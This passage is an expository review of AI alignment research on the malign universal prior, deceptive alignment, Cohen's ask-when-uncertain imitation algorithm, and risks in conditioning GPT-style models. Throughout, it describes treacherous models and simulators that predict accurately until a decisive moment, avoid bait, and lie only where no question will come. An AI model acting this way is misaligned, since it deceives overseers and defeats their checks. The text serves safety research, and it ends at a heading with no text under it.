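Matolcsi thinks asking for probabilities at all is a bigger mistake. A decision in a real universe may determine what happens to a large part of it, while a decision in a simulation that takes little compute affects very little. People should therefore weight each possibility by how much their decision would matter if it were true. In the example above, war has a 70-point advantage if the world is real, and surrender has a 20-point advantage if it is simulated. Weighted by probability, these advantages are 0.7 and 19.8 points, so war is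 the better choice if the real decision matters more than about 28 times as much as the simulated one.

Matolcsi applies the same rule to himself. While writing about simulations alone in a small room, he thought he was probably in a simulation of such a moment, and that there was a decent chance he would see a thank-you message in the sky when he finished. But he would have refused a $100 bet that the message would appear, because the money would be worthless if the simulation then ended.

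This reply works only if the difference in stakes is larger than the simulators' advantage in probability. If they have a 100-bit advantage and the preferences on each side are equally strong, a real decision has to matter about 10^30 times as much as a simulated one. Matolcsi notes that simulators in a huge universe could run very large simulations or promise rewards outside them, but he still expects real decisions to matter far more overall.

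Kosoy had considered this reply in 2016. She agreed that an AI that already knows its goals should usually act as if it were outside a simulation, since its copies outside have much more influence. Updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the policy that does best across all the situations it might be in, gives the same answer, though she thought the difference in stakes was enough to justify it without that theory. But an AI that is still learning its goals has no settled measure of what is at stake. If it learns them by watching a person and inferring what that person wants, a superintelligence that Kosoy calls Mu could lead it to conclude that the person is a "muman", who looks human but has Mu's values. The AI would then pursue Mu's goals whether or not it was in a simulation. Yudkowsky described a similar danger for an AI that infers its programmers' wishes from their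 keystrokes. Christiano agreed that every credible proposal for learning goals still relies on something like the universal prior.

Another reader asked why the AI couldn't just ignore Mu. Mu can tamper only with simulated people, so a real AI that disregarded simulations would learn its real user's goals. But the designers would have to define formally which hypotheses count as simulations, and nobody has a good definition. A commenter on Matolcsi's post suggested an oracle that aims only to give accurate answers to its makers in the real universe, which would need the same definition.

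Two commenters on Wyeth's post disagreed about whether a better decision theory could solve the problem. The first proposed that an agent should refuse to do what simulators want. Simulators would then have no reason to simulate it, so the hypothesis that it is in a simulation would become improbable. The second objected that every decision theory needs a model of the situation, and that the model comes from the prior. The agent would experience a malign hypothesis as its own world model predicting that most actions end in disaster, rather than as an outside threat, and it cannot choose to disregard what it believes. The first commenter's proposal relied on reasoning about what would be true if the agent's own policy were different, for which there is no accepted formal theory.

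Another commenter under the same post argued that if the universal prior gives the simulators' universe the weight it deserves, the simulators are offering the predictor a fair trade, in which it helps them and gets a share of their much more important universe. If the prior gives that universe too much weight, the offer is a scam, and the predictor cannot detect it from any data as long as the simulation matches reality. Wyeth thought experience would correct the error once promised rewards failed to arrive, though belief in threats could last longer because an agent that obeys never finds out whether they were real. The commenter replied that the agent might do something irreversible before the error was corrected.

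### Removing the boundary

Kosoy's own remedy is to have each hypothesis describe the whole universe from outside, instead of from the predictor's point of view. In the theory that Kosoy and Appel set out in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the agent knows its own source code and searches each hypothetical universe for places where that code is running. It should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there. The hypothesis then needs no bridge rules, so simulators can't gain by offering shorter ones. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree, which would rule out the split between an AI and its user, but she hasn't proved it.

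Christiano accepted that removing bridge rules takes away one of the simulators' advantages, but he thought they would keep the importance update, so the problem would remain and confidence thresholds would still not work. Without bridge rules a hypothesis consists of the laws of physics, and Kosoy saw nothing about those laws that a simulation would explain better than the true hypothesis does. Christiano preferred an agent that chooses actions for their consequences and uses induction only to predict those consequences. Simulators might then dominate its expectations about its own experiences without dominating what it cares about. Kosoy thought her theory already did something like this, and they did not settle how the two proposals differ.

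Kosoy also suspects that a Cartesian predictor could learn physicalism by itself. One of its hypotheses might contain an agent that reasons about the universe from outside and aims to keep its own weight high. Such an agent would resist the distant simulators, but it would have its own goals inside the predictor. Kosoy says this could be "out of the frying pan and into the fire".

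## From the ideal predictor to trained networks, 2019 to 2021

No computer can run the universal prior, but people do train neural networks to make predictions. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, usually by gradient descent, so that the network makes fewer errors on a set of examples. Like Solomonoff induction, training favours programs that fit the data. Between 2019 and 2021, several researchers asked whether it could also favour programs with aims of their own.

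### Optimizers that arise in training

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) supplied most of the vocabulary for this question in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The definition concerns how a system works, not what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching.

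Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through settings of a network's weights. The network it produces may also be an optimizer, for instance if it compares plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. Such a network is called a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. Programmers specify the training objective but not the learned optimizer's own objective, which can be any objective that happened to produce good scores in training.

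The paper's example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes and gets a reward for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so an agent that wants to reach doors and an agent that wants to reach red things get identical rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent would skilfully find its way to a red object instead of a door. Human evolution is a looser comparison, since natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people often decide to have no children.

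Learned optimizers resemble the agents in Christiano's argument, but they arise in a different way and in a different place.

| | Learned optimizer | Consequentialist inside a hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A trained network that searches for ways to reach an objective | An agent living in a universe that some program computes |
| Where it sits | It is the network itself, running on a real computer | It is a small part of what the program computes |
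| What selects it | Gradient descent, which changes the weights to reduce errors in training | The prior favours its program for being short, and the data then leave the program in the mixture for as long as its output fits |
| How it affects predictions | Its computation produces the network's output | It has to find and control the place the program reads |

Hubinger and colleagues warned against picturing a learned optimizer as a smaller agent hiding in the network. They also wanted to replace the older term "optimization daemon" because it made the problem sound too anthropomorphic. Christiano had such daemons in mind when he asked about the smallest circuits.

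What the paper calls deceptive alignment combines the two ideas. A learned optimizer may understand the training objective and pursue it only as a means to another goal, just as Christiano's agents predict well to keep their weight. This version of the argument requires training to favour networks with goals over networks that predict equally well without them, but it doesn't require simple universes, civilizations that evolve in them or guesses about output channels.

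### The prior a network brings to its data

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data. Which one training produces depends on details of the method, such as whether it favors small weights or weights that gradient descent can reach easily. A network therefore has an implicit prior, although nobody chose it as a description of what is likely to be true. In 2020 Christiano argued that this prior is "wrong" because it is far from what a thoughtful person would believe after seeing the same data. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later exposition, traces the argument through two of his posts from that year, *Inaccessible information* and *Better priors as a safety problem*.

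Christiano used "universal prior" more broadly than Solomonoff did. He counted a prior P as universal if, for every computable prior Q, there is a constant c such that

$$P(x) > c\,Q(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

Any two universal priors come to agree given enough data. With limited data, the constant factor between them matters a great deal, because a universal prior can contain the same belief both directly, as a program that makes the matching predictions, and indirectly, as a program that works out a better prior and then predicts with it. Xu's python^10, in which the shortest programs first switch to ordinary Python, is an example of the indirect route.

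Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct program for some data takes 1,000 bits. Specifying an agent that reasons its way to a better prior takes 300 bits, and encoding the same data under that prior takes 500. The indirect route then takes 800 bits in total and has 2^200 times the weight of the direct program.

Christiano expected an intelligent agent to find a better prior fairly easily, even if it knew nothing about its particular world. It could start from "I think, therefore I am" and ignore every hypothesis under which it doesn't exist or its choices make no difference. He thought the simplest good priors would be goal-directed, meaning that they would try to predict well. He made this claim about neural networks as well as Solomonoff induction. He didn't count bits for networks, so that part of the claim rests on an analogy and his judgment of what is simple.

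He saw two dangers. The first concerns questions whose answers people can't check. A network could learn to answer them truthfully, or it could learn to give whatever answer would look best to its trainers. Both approaches get the same scores on questions people can check, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains why the second may be much simpler, since it involves only what the trainers can see. An AI meant to serve people's real interests needs true answers to the questions people can't check, while an AI with a simple goal whose success anyone can measure may never need them. A prior that handles only the checkable questions well would therefore give the AI with the simple goal an advantage.

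The second danger is the one from 2016, applied to networks. The simplest network that fits the data might have an unrelated goal and predict well only while someone is checking. Christiano called both dangers huge obstacles in theory. He was unsure how serious they would be in practice, but thought there was a reasonable chance they would cause trouble.

His remedy was to give the system a better prior at the start, by learning one from people. Suppose a forecaster has 100 past questions with known answers and a large pile of new questions about the coming years. Christiano would search for a document Z, perhaps a few pages of assumptions, trends and estimates, that maximizes

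$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x, Z)$$

Here Prior(Z) is how plausible a person finds the document on its face, and f is a network that imitates how a person who accepted the document would answer question x. Suppose a person gives document A a probability of 1/8, a penalty of 3 bits, and document B a probability of 1/1,024, a penalty of 10 bits. On 100 past questions, people who rely on A lose 1 bit per question and people who rely on B lose 0.8 bits. The totals are 103 bits for A and 90 for B, so the search picks B. People then use B to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network learns to imitate them and answers the rest. People therefore do the generalizing from past to future questions, and the network only has to generalize from a random sample of the new questions to the others.

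This prevents one kind of error but not rare, deliberate ones. One reader pointed out that a network could give a catastrophic answer with very small probability. If it does so once in 100,000 answers on average, and people check 10,000 answers and use 100,000, there is about a 10% chance that the checks find a catastrophic answer and a 63% chance that at least one occurs in use. Christiano agreed that his method guarantees only average quality and needs another defence against rare failures.

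A few pages of notes would also limit the system to forecasts about as good as a human's. Christiano suggested replacing them with something as large as a library, which people would consult through other models. About a year later, according to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he had moved away from this idea and thought Z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network trained on the same data. Barnes, another researcher who explained the proposal, said on a podcast that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work.

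### What a perfect predictor would do

If a network's prior is the problem, would a flawless predictor be safe? The answer depends on a distinction Hubinger and colleagues drew in 2019 between outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the programmers want. Inner alignment means that the learned optimizer's own objective matches the training objective. In the maze, if the programmers wanted the agent to reach doors, the reward was right, and the agent that pursued red things failed only on inner alignment.

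Evan Hubinger later proposed a way to test outer alignment separately. A training objective passes if every model that performs optimally on it is aligned with our goals. He applied the test in an overview of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, two of which relied on prediction. In one, a model would answer only scientific and technical questions, and in the other, people would study the inside of a predictive model to learn what it knows. Hubinger thought that both probably failed the test, because he saw optimal prediction as Bayesian inference on the universal prior, which Christiano had given reasons to think is malign.

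*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, a January 2021 post by Lukas, answers him. Lukas first points out that Hubinger's overview approved of a different proposal, in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model. Imitating someone means predicting what they will do and then doing it, so if prediction fails the test, imitation fails too.

Lukas then disputes the step from optimal prediction to the universal prior. Different universal priors make different predictions, so some do better than others. Hubinger had defined optimal performance as the lowest possible loss on every piece of data the model ever encounters. Agents can't manipulate the predictions of a model that meets this standard, because steering a forecast makes it less accurate.

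Two hypothetical models, X and Y, give the same answers to a million training questions, but Y then gives a false answer to one question on which an important decision depends. Y may still be optimal in the sense of doing the best one can with the training data and a universal prior, because programs like Y may hold most of the weight, though it does not have the lowest loss on everything it will ever be given. Nobody can tell X from Y before the crucial question comes up.

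Lukas therefore classifies the malign prior as an inner alignment problem. He notes that the worry is the same for Solomonoff induction and gradient descent. In both cases, the method's built-in biases may favour agents that predict well in training and then turn against people once they use the system.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed in the comments on *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*. He argued that Solomonoff induction is a learning process, while the test concerns the end point, where the data are infinite and the universal prior is no longer malign.

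Another commenter thought that Lukas had just changed the definition so that prediction would pass. A model can't tell whether it is in a simulation, so requiring it to behave as if it were not seemed to assume something that might be false. Lukas replied that an ideal predictor should expect simulators only if there are some, because with endless data from our world it would notice whether anyone ever intervened. He conceded that nobody has such data, and the two agreed that much of their disagreement was about words.

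A third comment went further and argued that "prediction" is not a definite objective. Expected loss is only defined once someone supplies a prior, and the answer to Hubinger's question may depend on the choice of prior. If the objective is to get the future right, it is safe enough, but then almost all of the difficulty lies in achieving it.

Hubinger and Lukas seem to have agreed that malign agents could survive any finite training set, and to have disagreed about whether the problem lay in the objective or in the method used to pursue it. If Lukas is right, researchers can keep the objective of accurate prediction and concentrate on finding out how a trained model would answer questions it hasn't yet been given.

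Lukas made an exception for predictions that affect what they predict. If people act on a model's forecasts of everything a camera will see, the model might get its lowest loss by giving forecasts that make the world easy to predict. That danger would exist under any prior.

### The first application to GPT-3

Lukas also applied the malign prior to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Describing how an optimal GPT-3 would behave requires defining the right probabilities for any text someone might type into it. For an image classifier, one can imagine asking a person to label each new image. GPT-3 learned from text that people had already written, and there are far more possible prompts than there is such text. Given a prompt that begins "Hi I'm Lukas and", it can't rely on how some fixed person would react. It has to infer what kind of world, and what kind of writer, most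 probably produced those words.

One way to define the right answers is to use the probabilities that a universal prior, conditioned on GPT-3's training data, assigns to every continuation. Lukas rejected this definition because the usual arguments about malign agents would apply to it, and almost no training objective could then pass Hubinger's test.

He preferred to use quantum chance. His definition starts from some moment in the past, takes all the ways history could have gone, weighted by their quantum probabilities, and keeps those in which someone by 2020 had trained a model like GPT-3 on exactly the same text. Most of these worlds contain further text that the researchers left out of training, and this text defines the right distribution. The date excludes histories in which distant descendants simulate the year 2020. Lukas found the definition contrived. He also worried that a prompt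 no ordinary world would contain, such as the correct factors of a famous number that nobody has managed to factor, might make a strange set of worlds the most likely source.

The worry about the universal prior had thus reached GPT-style models by January 2021 at the latest. Lukas was describing an ideal that one might hold GPT-3 to, however, and did not claim that the trained model contained malign agents. Shah and Lukas also discussed a version of GPT-3 that could print a string so disturbing that its researchers would hand over control of the world. A model that aimed for the lowest total loss over all time might print it so that later text would be easy to predict. Lukas thought that ordinary training wouldn't teach this, because each wrong prediction pushes the weights away from repeating it, whatever questions come next. Shah tentatively agreed for plain gradient descent. But he expected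 training to teach it in some cases where an outer process also tunes the training settings, since that process could reward a model for the easy questions that followed.

The broader debate about what such models meant for AI safety was also growing. In June 2021, leogao (2021) shared personal intuitions on the subject in *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* and warned that experiments would probably disprove them within a year.

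### Asking when the leading hypotheses disagree

Nobody can tell model X from model Y in advance, so one defence is to keep both and stop when they disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) turned this idea into an algorithm with a proof. The algorithm learns to imitate a human demonstrator and can ask the demonstrator to take over at any step.

The algorithm starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. These might be all the programs that run within a certain time limit, weighted by length as in the universal prior. The algorithm updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it forms a top group from the candidates with the most weight. A candidate belongs to the group if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the candidates ranked above it. For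 each possible action, the algorithm finds the lowest probability that any member of the group gives to it, and takes the action with that probability. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the algorithm asks the demonstrator.

Suppose the demonstrator approves or refuses loan applications, and the top group has three members.

| Candidate | Approve | Refuse |
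|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 20% |
| C | 60% | 40% |
| Lowest value | 60% | 10% |

The algorithm approves the loan with a probability of 60%, refuses it with 10%, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining 30%. If we add a malign candidate that tries to cause a refusal by giving it a probability of 100%, the lowest probability that any candidate gives to approval falls to zero, while the lowest for refusal stays at 10%. The algorithm then asks 90% of the time, but it is no more likely than before to refuse the loan without asking.

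This protection holds as long as the true model of the demonstrator is in the top group. The algorithm is then never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action by itself. The true model stays in the group forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. If w is 1/1,000 and α is 1/100,000, that probability is at least 99%.

An algorithm that always asked would be perfectly safe and quite useless, so the paper also limits the asking. If θ is the probability of asking at step t, and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

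$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \theta_t^{3}\right] \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

The sum is finite, so the questions must become rarer, although they may never stop completely. A further theorem extends the protection from single actions to whole sequences of events. If an event would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it remains unlikely with the algorithm in charge.

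The limit on questions is very loose. With two actions and the values of w and α above, the right-hand side comes to about 5 × 10^19. The algorithm asked far fewer questions when Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million candidate models. Over 32,768 steps it asked an average of about 487 questions, or one in 1.5% of steps, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. None of the candidate models in that simulation was trying to deceive anyone. The proof also assumes that the true model is among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic, and that someone can estimate w well enough to choose α.

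Cohen announced the result in a post called *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Hubinger first objected that the proof assumed away the inner alignment problem by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian reasoner. He withdrew the objection after another commenter explained that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which can select candidates that are themselves optimizers. He still thought most of the danger came from the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating.

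### How many questions it would take

Christiano raised a different difficulty, the number of questions the algorithm may need to ask. Suppose there are N candidates of equal weight, one of them correct, and N decisions to make. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the bad candidates recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single bad candidate disagrees and the rest recommend the right action. Every decision therefore has one candidate disagreeing with all the others. The algorithm can't tell on which decision the lone dissenter is right, so it has to ask all N times.

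In this case the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano thought that w, the prior weight of a correct model of a human, was probably less than 2^(−10^14), which would make the guarantee worthless. Data would raise that weight by eliminating candidates that predict badly, so the weight of the treacherous candidates relative to the true one is what matters in the end.

Cohen thought the hard case was unrealistic for most of the learning process. If the algorithm first saw a paragraph of text, that one observation would eliminate at least half of the candidates ahead of the true one, because they would have predicted something else. Only later might the remaining candidates be ones that err on purpose, one at a time. He could accept a number of questions proportional to their advantage over the true candidate.

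Christiano considered this the central problem. If a model takes a trillion bits to describe, he wouldn't be surprised if an honest one took 100 bits more than a treacherous one. There would then be about 2^100 treacherous candidates for each honest one, if only because a shorter program can be padded with meaningless bits in that many ways. Working through them would take about 40 trillion years, even at a billion questions a second.

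Cohen guessed that the honest model is shorter than the treacherous one. Like the objection that Xu called "malign implies complex", this guess assumes that a treacherous model contains an honest one as a part. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, because a short program may generate a long one and then run it. A description of a human is surely compressible in this way. He added that if Cohen were right, no elaborate algorithm would be necessary, because one could use the shortest model that fits.

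Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about whether treacherous candidates would cooperate to use up the questions the demonstrator was willing to answer. Cohen expected many of them to choose the same few important moments, so that one question would expose them together, because no candidate gains by wasting its only chance at a dull moment to help the others. Christiano replied that it is a mistake for a candidate to lie when the algorithm is sure to ask. If people can answer a billion questions and face two billion competent treacherous candidates, some of the two billion best opportunities must have at most an even chance of a question, and a competent candidate would use one of those.

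One commenter sketched a rule that makes the dependence explicit, for a demonstrator who always makes the same choice in the same situation. Assume that the malign candidates together have a weight of at most ε and that the true model has at least δ. Discard every candidate with less than δ at the start. For a choice between two actions, add up the weight behind each one and act without asking only if one side leads by more than ε, or if nobody supports the other side. The malign candidates are then too few to have changed the result. The number of questions comes to roughly

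$$\log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \frac{\epsilon}{\delta}$$

The first term is small because, while plenty of weight remains, each question splits it almost evenly and removes about half. After that, a question may remove only one candidate, and about ε/δ candidates can remain.

Christiano accepted that this settled the number of questions for such a demonstrator, and expected the second term to be squared for people who choose partly at random. Whether ε/δ is small or something like 2^100 is the same unsettled question about description lengths that he and Cohen had argued over for the universal prior. He also pointed out that training a network is more like finding the single best candidate than keeping a weighted list. A system using the commenter's rule would have to run about ε/δ candidates at every step, so even with a ratio of 1,000, each prediction would take about a thousand times as much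 computation.

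## How writers in 2022 applied the argument to GPT-style models

Cohen's algorithm requests help when its candidate models disagree, but a GPT-style model is a single network, so it has no other candidates to compare. In 2022, several alignment researchers hoped to use a much stronger version of such a model to produce safety research. They planned to write documents describing a favourable situation, such as a world that had spent decades on AI safety, and let the model continue them. They called this method conditioning because such a prompt amounts to asking what would have followed the text if it had been in the training data. Evan Hubinger wrote or mentored much of this work.

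Writers in 2022 worried that the most probable continuation might be the work of an agent with its own aims. They had four different agents in mind, and an objection to the claim about one agent often does not refute the claims about the others.

| Manipulating agent | Where it would be | How it reaches the reader |
|---|---|---|
| A future AI | In our world's future, or in a history much like ours | It wrote the text that the model predicts |
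| A distant simulator | Outside the world that the text describes | The model treats it as the source of its inputs |
| Agents inside another predictor | In programs that an ideal predictor would run | The model predicts that predictor's distorted answer |
| A simulated agent | In the model's prediction of one particular text | The prompt calls for its words |

### A future AI as the author

Adam Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) takes up Hubinger's question of whether extra text in a prompt could expose a deceptive AI behind a model's answers. In the example, a prompt introduces Alice as the world's best alignment researcher, and the model's continuation of an interview with her does well on every test. The same answers could come from an honest expert, an overconfident person who got lucky, or an AI that has other goals but gives the expected answers.

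Jermyn proposed using bait to test whether Alice is hostile. In one version, the leaders of a desperate country promise control of their military to any superhuman AI that helps them destroy their enemy. A hostile Alice gains by accepting and an aligned one would refuse, so people can ask the model what observers in that world would see. But Alice could decide in advance never to take bait, and push humanity towards her goals so gently that everyone thought the choices were their own. Jermyn concluded that bait can detect only open betrayal.

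He thought asking the model for humans' work was more promising. In his main example, humanity bans machine learning research in 2000, restricts chips with more than 10,000 transistors, and spends 2% of GDP on alignment for two thousand years. In the year 4000, researchers publish a textbook, and others spend a century checking its proofs. The model then writes out the textbook.

A commenter was nervous about prompting a model with a history of two thousand years of perfect restraint, "because the solomonoff prior is malign". Such restraint is very unlikely, so the likeliest world that fits the prompt might be one in which an AI took over long ago and staged the whole history so that people like us would simulate it and copy the AI's work. Jermyn replied that description length isn't relevant, because the model's prior comes from an enormous amount of text and doesn't evidently favor short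 programs.

Jermyn was right that nobody is counting bits here, but the commenter's worry doesn't depend on bits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt asks for an alignment paper from 2040. The model gives a 10% prior probability to the author being an AI with its own aims. The prompt also describes the paper as a complete solution that every leading expert endorses, and such a text is 20 times likelier from that AI than from a human. Bayes' rule gives

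$$\frac{0.1 \times 20}{0.1 \times 20 + 0.9 \times 1} = \frac{2}{2.9} \approx 69\%$$

If the text were only 5 times likelier from an AI, the result would be 36%, and if it were 100 times likelier, 92%.

James Lucassen and Hubinger explained where such a factor comes from in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022). They assume that a capable AI foresees which conditions people will set and arranges its own world to meet them. If ordinary history would meet a condition with probability x, the odds that an AI is behind it rise by a factor of 1/x. A condition that ordinary history would meet one time in twenty therefore gives a factor of 20. In their example, an AI that has secretly conquered its world has people do a thousand years of fake alignment research. This takes the AI little effort, and if people elsewhere are simulating that world, they will build an AI from code the first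 AI wrote.

This claim keeps only part of Christiano's argument. It doesn't need a simple universe (step 1), because people build the AI, and the AI doesn't have to guess an output channel (step 3), because the output is its own paper. The AI still wants to influence whoever reads the predictions (step 2). The importance update (step 4) takes another form, in which the AI gains probability by aiming at the conditions that people would ask about. The AI can skip the first half of step 5, earning trust with a record of good predictions, because the language model has already earned that trust.

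Lucassen and Hubinger didn't conclude that people should avoid such requests. They compared asking the model for the result of a plan with carrying out the plan in reality. Let n be the chance that the predicted world is free of hostile AI before anyone adds a condition, and c the chance that the plan would succeed in such a world. After conditioning on success, the chance that the world is still free of hostile AI is

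$$\frac{nc}{nc + (1-n)}$$

With n at 90% and c at 5%, the chance of success is 31%, the remainder after the 69% in the example. Carrying out the plan directly succeeds only 5% of the time, so the request is the better choice. This holds as long as n is above 1/(2 − c), here about 51%. The calculation assumes that a genuine paper guarantees success and that a hostile one is fatal. It also compares the request with only one poor plan, and another approach with a 50% chance of success would be better than the request.

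Splitting a request can also help. Suppose a plan needs two independent breakthroughs, each with a 10% chance, and n is again 90%. Asking for both at once gives an 8% chance that the result is genuine. Asking for each in a separate run gives a 22% chance that both results are genuine.

Jermyn objected in the comments that everything depends on the AI foreseeing the condition. If people chose at random among ten equally good conditions, the AI could be ready for the right one at most 10% of the time, and the factor would shrink tenfold. Lucassen answered with an example of four mutually exclusive helpful events, each with a probability of 1/8. If people pick one at random, a hostile AI guesses it a quarter of the time, which is twice the natural rate. But conditioning on "one of the four happens", which has a probability of 1/2, also doubles the odds, so randomizing is no better than asking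 for something vaguer. Jermyn accepted this and concluded that people should set the least specific condition that is sufficient. Lucassen still wanted a proof before abandoning randomization.

In a follow-up that July, Jermyn had already moved to milder requests. People could ask for five years of future posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, either with no further condition or on the condition that researchers spend more of their time on the questions that seem most important. They could also ask for an essay in which a researcher regrets what the field neglected. They could not then present the five years of research as already existing today and ask for five more, because when research appears from nowhere, a powerful AI is almost certainly involved.

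To get more time, Jermyn would write a prompt that first delays AI by ordinary means, such as an American ban on exporting chip designs, and only then adds stranger conditions, such as a religion that sees dignity only in human work. The order matters because a hidden AI is the obvious explanation for such a religion, unless the prompt has already made AI very unlikely in that period, in which case the religion needs some human explanation.

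In *Training goals for large language models* (July 2022), Johannes Treutlein raised a similar worry about the model's built-in biases. Like Lukas, he saw that training text doesn't determine how a model should continue an unfamiliar prompt. The continuation then depends on the model's biases, which he thought might be misaligned, as the universal prior's might be. The model might come to treat every sufficiently intelligent author on alignment as a deceiver trying to get an unsafe AI built.

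His safeguard was to stay close to familiar text. The model would criticize drafts, summarize posts and expand outlines, and would then train on the research that people produced with its help. Treutlein pointed out that a model's small errors matter more when it is conditioned on something unlikely. For instance, a model might mistakenly give a probability of one in a million to a world where a hidden AI satisfies every request. This error has no visible effect on ordinary prompts. But if the model is given a condition that only one in a million ordinary worlds meets, it will assign about half of the probability to the world with the hidden AI.

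### Whether the models of the time predicted the future at all

If a model answers a request for a paper from 2040 by predicting what someone today would write while pretending to be in 2040, the prediction involves no future AI. One reader of Treutlein's post searched LessWrong for posts "from the future", and the first result was a game of writing Wikipedia articles from later years. The reader argued that the training data already include people pretending in this way, so they are the most likely source of the continuation. Treutlein agreed that prompting a model trained on human text probably won't produce a textbook from the future, though he thought a very powerful model that could also take in observations might.

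*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) reports some evidence from versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", one version generated text that began with regret that no single solution exists. When the researchers added "ARC Technical Report" to the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, the continuation was presented as a full solution. These were first attempts with a handful of prompts, and the second continuation may only reflect how such a report would sound.

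Hubinger and colleagues also had another version judge whether newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 but accepted the same article with an earlier date. Its judgments were erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted reports of snow in New York in July. The researchers leaned weakly towards the view that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction.

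A model that predicts text from the present isn't necessarily safer. A full solution to alignment is so unlikely to appear today that, given a convincing report of one, the model might infer that a malign superintelligence has tricked everybody. Hubinger and colleagues noted that this effect could be limited because the model might instead infer that alignment research is further along in the world of the prompt. That explanation has some fixed probability, however astonishing the report is, so the factor of 20 in the example of the 2040 paper could grow only up to a limit.

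They thought people could probably train a model to make real forecasts by showing it texts in date order or labeling each text with its date and web address. A request for a text from 2040 would then produce a forecast of what will actually be written that year, so the question of who is writing in 2040 would arise again.

### A distant simulator behind the inputs

Treutlein also mentioned that the manipulator could be a misaligned simulator rather than an author in our world. The model might conclude that it is in a simulation, and that the simulator controls the text it predicts and may change that text at some point. Of the four claims, this one is closest to Christiano's.

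The argument for GPT-style models keeps step 2, in which someone outside our world wants to influence a predictor's users, and step 5, in which the simulator supplies accurate text until changing it would serve its aims. It can do without step 1, because the simulators may live in a universe like ours, as in Matolcsi's version. Step 3 is different because a trained network doesn't run the simulators' universe and read off a part of it. The network would have to work out in general terms what simulators would do. According to Kosoy's general argument, any capable enough Cartesian reasoner can do this. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 4, and on why training would favour this hypothesis over the ordinary one.

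Treutlein argued that a model already has to represent people who plan and deceive in order to predict text, so one more deceiver may add only a little complexity. But Treutlein also argued that the simulators' advantage in simplicity may be much smaller than in the camera example, because a language model has to continue prompts from millions of different authors. Singling out one important author doesn't help a hypothesis predict the others, so it may have to be as complex as the honest hypothesis.

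One possible answer is that the training set is a single long sequence on which important decisions depend, so simulators could target all of it and recover some of the saving. The size of that saving is as uncertain as it was for the camera, and a network trained by gradient descent may not be affected by it at all.

Treutlein also hoped that text would be safer to predict than most data. A model of human writing needs human concepts, and the simplest such model might have something like a human view of the world, with no simulators in it. He saw two weaknesses in this argument. First, a view of the world could be human in nearly every respect and still include a few agents trying to break out of their simulation. Second, predicting text well sometimes requires knowing more than its author did. A journalist reporting on an event has sources, but a model that sees only the headline has to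 infer what kind of world would produce that event, which creates pressure for the model to become very good at such inferences.

For this case, Treutlein again proposed using prompts that look like training text, but for a different reason. If the model can't distinguish a new prompt from one it might have seen in training, it can't tell when the simulator would change the text, and the accurate behaviour should carry over. This would fail if the model could reconstruct everything about its training and later use from the training text. Treutlein doubted that the text contains enough information for that, and thought a bias towards both speed and simplicity might also prevent it.

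To avoid dealing with simulated consequentialists, Lucassen and Hubinger assume that the model cannot consider the possibility that aliens are simulating the whole world.

In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues treated a related assumption as a requirement for good prediction. They built on a report by Christiano and others about a predictor that forecasts what a security camera will show. If a thief puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in its vault, the forecast is the same as if the diamond were safe. So a good predictor needs to model both the world and the camera. A language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training data. People write things, some of their writing reaches the internet, and a company collects, filters and encodes it.

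Hubinger and colleagues require that the model's conception of this camera be "fixed" and "physical". Suppose one model aims to predict the text that a particular company collected on Earth, and another aims to predict whatever arrives at its input. If both conclude that they are probably in a simulation, only the second has a reason to predict what the simulator will send next, because text that a simulator makes up isn't what the company collected. This requirement resembles Kosoy's remedy, which also replaces the predictor's own inputs with a description of the physical world.

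As with Lukas's models X and Y, we can't distinguish these two models by their training scores. The requirement also affects the claim about future AIs. If the camera stops recording on a fixed date before 2040, an AI from 2040 can't have written anything the camera records, but the model can't provide research from 2040 either.

Hubinger and colleagues thought that training on text is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, because they considered prediction a simple objective and thought a network is more likely to adopt a simple objective than a complicated one. They wanted tools for inspecting a network's workings to address the remaining risk. Without some knowledge of those workings, they wrote, people can't safely do anything with a predictor, since it could behave in any way on unfamiliar prompts.

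### A model that predicts a malign predictor

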